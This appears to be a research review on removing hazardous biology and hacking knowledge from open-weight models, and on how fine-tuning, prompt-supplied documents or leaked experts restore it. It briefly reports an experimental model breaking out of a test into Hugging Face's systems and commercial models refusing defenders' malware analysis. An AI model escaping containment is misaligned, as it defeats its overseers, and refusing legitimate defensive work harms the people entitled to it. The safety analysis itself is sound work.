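Pretraining data influences how a model behaves by default, and adding good examples seems to work better than removing bad ones. But someone who fine-tunes a model for misuse is trying to change that default. People can easily strip refusals from a model, which suggests that its willingness to help with harmful requests is easy to restore. Facts therefore remain a better target than behavior for a developer who wants removal to hinder deliberate misuse.

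### Hazardous documents in the prompt

A filtered model can still read, so a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. To measure how much this helps, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers their filter was meant to catch and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered the questions first without the abstracts, then with the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well.

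Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, largely prevented models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking failed many questions even when given abstracts that contained the answers. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence and combination of defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone with the right document could simply read it. But a model might still help if the questions were hard, and the paper gives two different accounts of their difficulty. The main text says that a non-expert with the abstract could answer them easily, in which case the model adds little. However, the instructions to Claude, printed in an appendix, asked for challenging PhD-level questions that required solid background knowledge as well as the source paper. If Claude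 followed those instructions, the filtered models supplied some understanding that a novice would lack, so a novice with the document would still benefit from the model.

Each question also drew on a single abstract that the researchers had already chosen. A real project would involve finding and combining many documents, some wrong or irrelevant. That should be harder for a model that wasn't trained on the subject, but this test doesn't measure how much harder.

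### Gathering hazardous knowledge in one place

Even when the goal is to remove facts, developers who filter training data have to decide what to do with documents that contain both hazardous and useful ones. *Knowledge localisation* makes these decisions matter less by steering what the model learns from such documents into weights that the developer deletes before release.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by sorting the training data into three groups. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights. During training on text labelled as harmless, the method sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any of the weights.

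The method's main advantage over filtering is in how it handles hazardous text that the labels miss. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, they absorb most of what the model learns about it, even from unlabelled text. Shilov and colleagues measure how much escapes into the rest of the model:

leakage = T_equivalent ÷ T_missed

Leakage is the number of hazardous tokens an ordinary model would have to read to know as much about the subject as the finished model does, divided by the number of hazardous tokens the labels missed. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Spanish stood in for the hazardous subject. The labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, but the finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100%, because the model learns normally from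 whatever gets through. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

The same team then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation removed more biology than either filter. It damaged the three neighbouring subjects less than the wider filter did, but more than the narrower one. It needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

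The localised model took 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to recover, as did the model trained with the wider filter. The model trained with the narrower filter took 325 steps, and one that had unlearned biology with RMU took only 50. The 350 steps covered 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original Wikipedia data. In this small test, localisation was about as durable as filtering.

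Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each subject its own removable module. Every layer of their model has a core, E_core, and several smaller modules, E_i, whose outputs add up:

output = E_core(h) + Σ m_i · E_i(h)

Here h is the layer's input, and m_i is 1 if module i is present and 0 if it isn't. The modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core only about half the time.

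One such model, with 800 million parameters, closely matched five separately trained models that each had different subjects filtered out, and it used about a fifth of the training compute. It did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Without the relevant module, it predicted text on a removed subject about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure overstates how much knowledge of the subject remained, because much of a small model's skill at predicting a virology paper is just skill at predicting English. The researchers suspect this is why the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

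There is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning can restore the removed abilities. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens for each removed subject, roughly 1/600 of the number used in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect more data to restore some of the ability. They also don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

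### Cutting experts out of a finished model

Shilov's and Roland's methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate the knowledge in existing models. Their method, REX, works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from those used most heavily for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training concentrated hazardous knowledge in the copies and let it fade from the originals. The team then removed the copies and used a light round of RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

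They tried this on three open-weight models, including the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, then trained them further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

| Model | Original | After removal | Fine-tuned first, experts cut out afterwards | Experts cut out first, fine-tuned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
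| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.5's accuracy rose only to 42.8%. They fine-tuned the model with its hazardous experts attached, so that the experts absorbed any relevant learning, and then removed them. A developer can do this before release, but people who download the public version don't have those experts. The scores in the last column better indicate the effect of fine-tuning the public version. In those tests, the models regained between half and two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost.

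They did so even though the researchers had taken the life sciences out of the fine-tuning data, so much of the removed knowledge must still have been in the weights. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores from after the experts were cut out but before the RMU step, at 62.9% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning may have undone only the RMU, leaving in place the loss of about 20 points from cutting out the experts. Gemma 4 doesn't fit this explanation, since it had scored 70.2% at that stage and finished well below that.

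REX still lasted longer than RMU alone. The same fine-tuning took models treated only with RMU back to between 71.5% and 81.0%. An attacker who fine-tuned on hazardous texts would presumably recover more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Removing biosecurity knowledge this way also removed some ordinary biology knowledge. Scores on MMLU fell by 4 to 6 points, mostly because of losses in ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the exam. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% in those subjects after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone.

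### Hacking and ordinary programming

Hacking skills are harder to separate out than hazardous biology knowledge because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Fixing a security flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, and training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what teaches a model to program, so few people would want to use the resulting model.

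A filter can more easily remove specialised writing about security. The closest thing to a public test of this is the comparison Roland and colleagues made with their modules. They trained some of their filtered models without about 40 million tokens of cybersecurity research papers, but with a large amount of general computer code. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the missing kind of text, on average across cybersecurity and the other removed subjects. They didn't test whether the models could find or exploit a flaw, which is what matters for misuse.

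REX lowered scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 51–59% to 26–29%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning the public versions raised scores only to about 36%, so the removal lasted better than in biology. MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. But WMDP tests what a model knows about hacking, and none of the general tests asked the models to write a program. The procedure may also have damaged more than facts about security, because Gemma 4's score on school maths problems dropped from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning restored most of that loss.

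Removing facts probably protects less against hacking than against biological misuse. A model that programs well can use a description of a flaw that someone puts in the prompt. gpt-oss fell short at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses for every user, and filtering out security papers would not stop hackers from benefiting. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible, by any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

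### Full versions for legitimate researchers

Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that an AI developer might remove to hinder bioweapons. Localisation could help them, because the AI developer can keep the full model for people it trusts. Shilov and colleagues suggest medical research and biosecurity as uses for the full model. They also cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start, so researchers might be better off with the full model than with a filtered one they have fine-tuned.

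Roland's modules allow finer choices, since four modules can be combined in 16 ways. A virology laboratory could have the virology module without the cybersecurity module. With REX, the full versions scored 2 to 6 points lower on WMDP than the original models after the same fine-tuning, so a researcher with access to a full version would lose fairly little.

However, the developer can't publish the full version's weights without defeating the purpose. Scientists who want to run the full model on their own machines, study its workings or adapt it would have to use the reduced version or apply for access, which may be hardest to get for those without a well-known institution behind them. The developer would also have to guard the removed experts. When Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back into the public version of Qwen3.5, its biosecurity score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. Those experts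 are only about 3% of the experts in each layer, so anyone who obtained a fairly small leaked file could restore most of what the developer had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for companies that run models on their own servers. The company could keep a single filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the hazardous documents. This relies on the filtered models' ability to use documents in the prompt. There would be no unfiltered model to leak, though the company would still have to protect the database. The arrangement would work better for researchers who need to look things up than for those who need a model with a deep grasp of the subject.

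## Whether the remaining obstacles would stop real misusers

Restoring a model's score on a biology exam doesn't harm anyone. To cause harm, a person also has to want to, and then has to carry out whatever the model helped them plan. Suppose N people would try. The number of successful attacks that removal prevents is then roughly

prevented = N · s · (u₁ − u₀)

Here s is the share of those people who are left without a knowledgeable model because of removal, u₁ is their chance of success with such a model, and u₀ is their chance without one. If 1,000 people would try, removal keeps the knowledge from half of them, and the knowledge would have raised their chances from 1% to 2%, removal prevents five attacks.

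The recovery experiments help estimate only part of s, because someone who can't restore a filtered model may be able to use a different one. They don't help estimate u₁ − u₀, which may be close to zero if a model can't help with the hard part of an attack.

### Whether data is the bottleneck

The computing needed to restore the models tested so far costs about as much as a restaurant meal for two, so the case for removal now depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get the other things they need. O'Brien and colleagues consider suitable data the main obstacle, citing the more than $200,000 it cost to make the WMDP benchmark. They add that assembling truly dangerous data may require rarer expertise.

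The $200,000 is weak evidence for this. Li and colleagues give it as the cost of writing and checking their 4,157 exam questions, or about $48 each. O'Brien's team instead fine-tuned its models on 24,453 documents that Li's team had collected from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. Li's team took its cybersecurity texts from the code-sharing site GitHub. Experts had to decide which papers were relevant, but the papers already existed.

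A real attacker may have a harder time than the experimenters, who had a collection of papers that closely matched the test. An attacker would have to know which parts of a huge literature matter, and somebody who knows that already has much of the knowledge the model is supposed to supply. Some of the most dangerous details may not be in any public paper. So data may be a real obstacle, mainly because choosing it takes expertise. That protects against a novice working alone, but much less against one who can download a model that an expert has already retrained.

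O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into building a hazardous dataset affects the results of training on it. A mediocre dataset might work almost as well as an excellent one, or hardly at all.

The obstacle is probably weakest for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public, and for hacking, because code and descriptions of known flaws are widely available online.

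### Skill and hardware

Fine-tuning a model takes some engineering skill, which AI models increasingly supply. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an internal test in which one of the company's open-weight models built a simulator of a walking human, including the software to train and evaluate it. The simulated figure at first collapsed within seconds, but the model diagnosed its own failures until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. Restoring a language model's knowledge is a different job, but a model that can do this kind of work makes engineering skill a weaker barrier.

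Checking whether fine-tuning has restored the removed knowledge may be harder than doing the fine-tuning. Researchers can check because they have an answer key and a matching model trained on unfiltered data. A novice has neither, and can't easily distinguish a correct answer about virology from a plausible wrong one.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, over 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and few people could retrain it on their own machines. Using it is much easier, because companies rent out access to open-weight models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a computer network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5.

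A very large model's size is a better protection against misuse when the hazardous knowledge is missing than when the model merely refuses to share it. An attacker can rent the published version of a model that refuses and look for a way around the refusals. To restore missing knowledge, the attacker has to retrain the model, either on hardware that few people have or through a company that can see what they are doing.

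### What WMDP scores leave out

WMDP is a rough measure even of factual knowledge. On the full biosecurity test, O'Brien's unfiltered model scored only slightly above the 46% that anyone could get by always picking the longest answer, without knowing any biology. The team's revised tests fix much of this problem, but many other papers report scores on the original test.

The questions also cover less dangerous knowledge than the benchmark's name suggests. Li and colleagues write that their questions on building biological agents mostly cover what "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". A model that fails those questions has lost knowledge its user could look up. Models did about as well on the more sensitive questions that Li's team withheld, but those were also multiple-choice.

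A bigger problem is that recalling a fact is different from carrying out a task. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP doesn't measure biological risk directly, and that this risk may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools. A virologist, for example, has to notice that a culture looks wrong and work out why. The difference is easier to see in hacking, where researchers can safely test the task itself. WMDP tests what a model knows about the tools and stages of an attack, whereas ExploitBench measures how far the model gets when given a real flaw in a web browser's code to exploit.

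These gaps make a recovered score hard to interpret. A model that regains 20 points on WMDP might have become much more useful to an attacker, or might only have relearned some textbook virology. Researchers have to watch people use models to find out which.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public randomised trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

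Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a modified version of a type common in gene therapy. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

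| Result | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped people grow cells, where the difference was statistically significant among regular attenders but just short of significance in the full group. People with models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

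That range includes both no help and a lot of help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

When participants tried to assemble DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Much of what these novices lacked seems to have been practical skill, which no filter can remove because a model can't do the work for them.

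Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, but could take longer than eight weeks and ask friends for help. Five people succeeded without any AI, so lack of access to a model doesn't rule out success.

### Novices at a computer

The results are very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had tried, though the experts couldn't use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

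The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a person will achieve with the model. The gap may narrow as people become better at using models.

Across the two studies, models helped a great deal with problems that have a written answer but little, if at all, with completing a laboratory procedure. Removing knowledge would therefore probably hinder planning and troubleshooting more than hands-on laboratory work. But both studies tested models from around mid-2025, and today's much more capable models may help more.

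Neither study compared a model that had lost hazardous knowledge with one that still had it, so they don't show how much filtering would reduce the help a novice gets. Hong's participants used only closed models, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The models Zhang and colleagues name are also closed, though participants could choose from a range of others. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how much an unfiltered open-weight model could help a novice, especially since open-weight models now trail closed ones by less than a year.

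A more direct trial would test three groups of novices on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, giving one group an unfiltered model, another a filtered model, and the third the filtered model after adversarial fine-tuning. If all three groups did equally well, neither the filter nor its removal would matter much. If the group with the filtered model did clearly worse, the recovery experiments would matter far more.

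### Using another model instead

An attacker who finds one model lacking can try the next. If R is the ability they can get out of a filtered model by fine-tuning it, and S is the ability of the best alternative they can use, then what they end up with is

max(R, S)

Suppose a model would score 80 on a test of dangerous ability without a filter, and a filter limits it to 50 even after fine-tuning. If another available model scores 70, the filter lowers the best score an attacker can get by 10 points, not 30.

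For hacking, good alternatives have arrived quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

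The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show a threat to small, poorly protected systems at most. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

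Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

Less than a month later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. If Moonshot had removed Kimi K3's hacking skills before publishing it, people who wanted an open-weight model for hacking would have had to use GLM-5.2 for about another month. The delay might have given some defenders time to fix flaws, but it wouldn't have kept the ability from anyone for long.

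### A filter on a leading model

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

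The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which shows that filtering can reduce hacking ability in a very large model. But the filtered model still beat Kimi K3, so releasing it would give attackers more than Moonshot's previous model did. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filter presumably applied only to the data the company added and left K3's existing knowledge of hacking in place. The filtered model's 81.0% score was also measured before any adversarial fine-tuning.

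There is less evidence on alternatives in biology. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a previous Moonshot model, covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss offer a rough comparison, since at least one other open-weight model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Those results are more than a year old, and developers have published much stronger models since.

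Misusers can also turn to closed models. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. The participants were working on assigned problems, though, and a company can ban someone who seems to be planning an attack. Still, filtering open-weight models achieves less against misusers if they can get similar answers from a closed one.

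Removal would matter more if most leading developers did it, or if the filtered model would otherwise have been far more capable than every alternative. Governments could help make removal more common among developers. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. It is unclear how the draft rules would apply to weights that anyone can download.

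If every developer removed hacking knowledge from its models, defenders would lose the use of it too. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model.

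### Misuse so far

The clearest harm from altered open-weight models comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of these have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that people will alter published models to do serious harm. It is weak evidence about biological or chemical attacks, though, because an image generator produces the harmful material itself, while a person with a retrained biology model still has to do all the laboratory work.

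Researchers have found text models that people fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, in addition to the applications built on stripped models that 10a Labs counted. These findings show that some people intend misuse and that models for it are available, but not how many attacks succeeded because of those models or whether the attackers could have managed with an ordinary one.

Research on terrorism describes mostly modest uses of AI. Broekaret and Clarke list propaganda, chatbots radicalising individuals, and some operational planning. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools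 to sophisticated ones. These assessments concern AI in general, not models with their safeguards removed.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major attack of this kind as still to come. Stephen Casper, who has worked on much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge from models, and his co-authors regard such an attack as a credible danger and make nine predictions about how it might happen.

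### What the lack of reports can show

If altered open-weight models had already made mass-casualty attacks easy, people would probably have noticed the attacks. The lack of any is evidence against the most alarming forecasts about the models available so far. It is much weaker evidence about rare events. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

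P(none) = e^(−λt)

If attacks occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% when the expected number is about three. Two years without an attack are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 1.5 a year. Even one such attack every ten years could be a catastrophe, and ruling out that rate would take about 30 years without an attack.

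Smaller incidents are also easy to miss. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking how people use open-weight models as one of the main problems in managing them. The company behind a closed model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds, so known cases will tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open ones just as often. If investigators recognised the role of an altered model in only a quarter of cases, two years without a report would be compatible with up to six cases a year.

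The US government's testing agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center, there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to people who ask for help with terrorism.

The lack of large attacks so far is even weaker evidence about whether removal works, because few developers have tried it on the models people use. Large attacks have probably been absent because few people want to carry them out and most who try fail at the practical work, rather than because models with the relevant knowledge were unavailable. More capable models could make the practical work easier by getting better at guiding people through it in the laboratory, but we can't tell from the record so far how soon that will happen.
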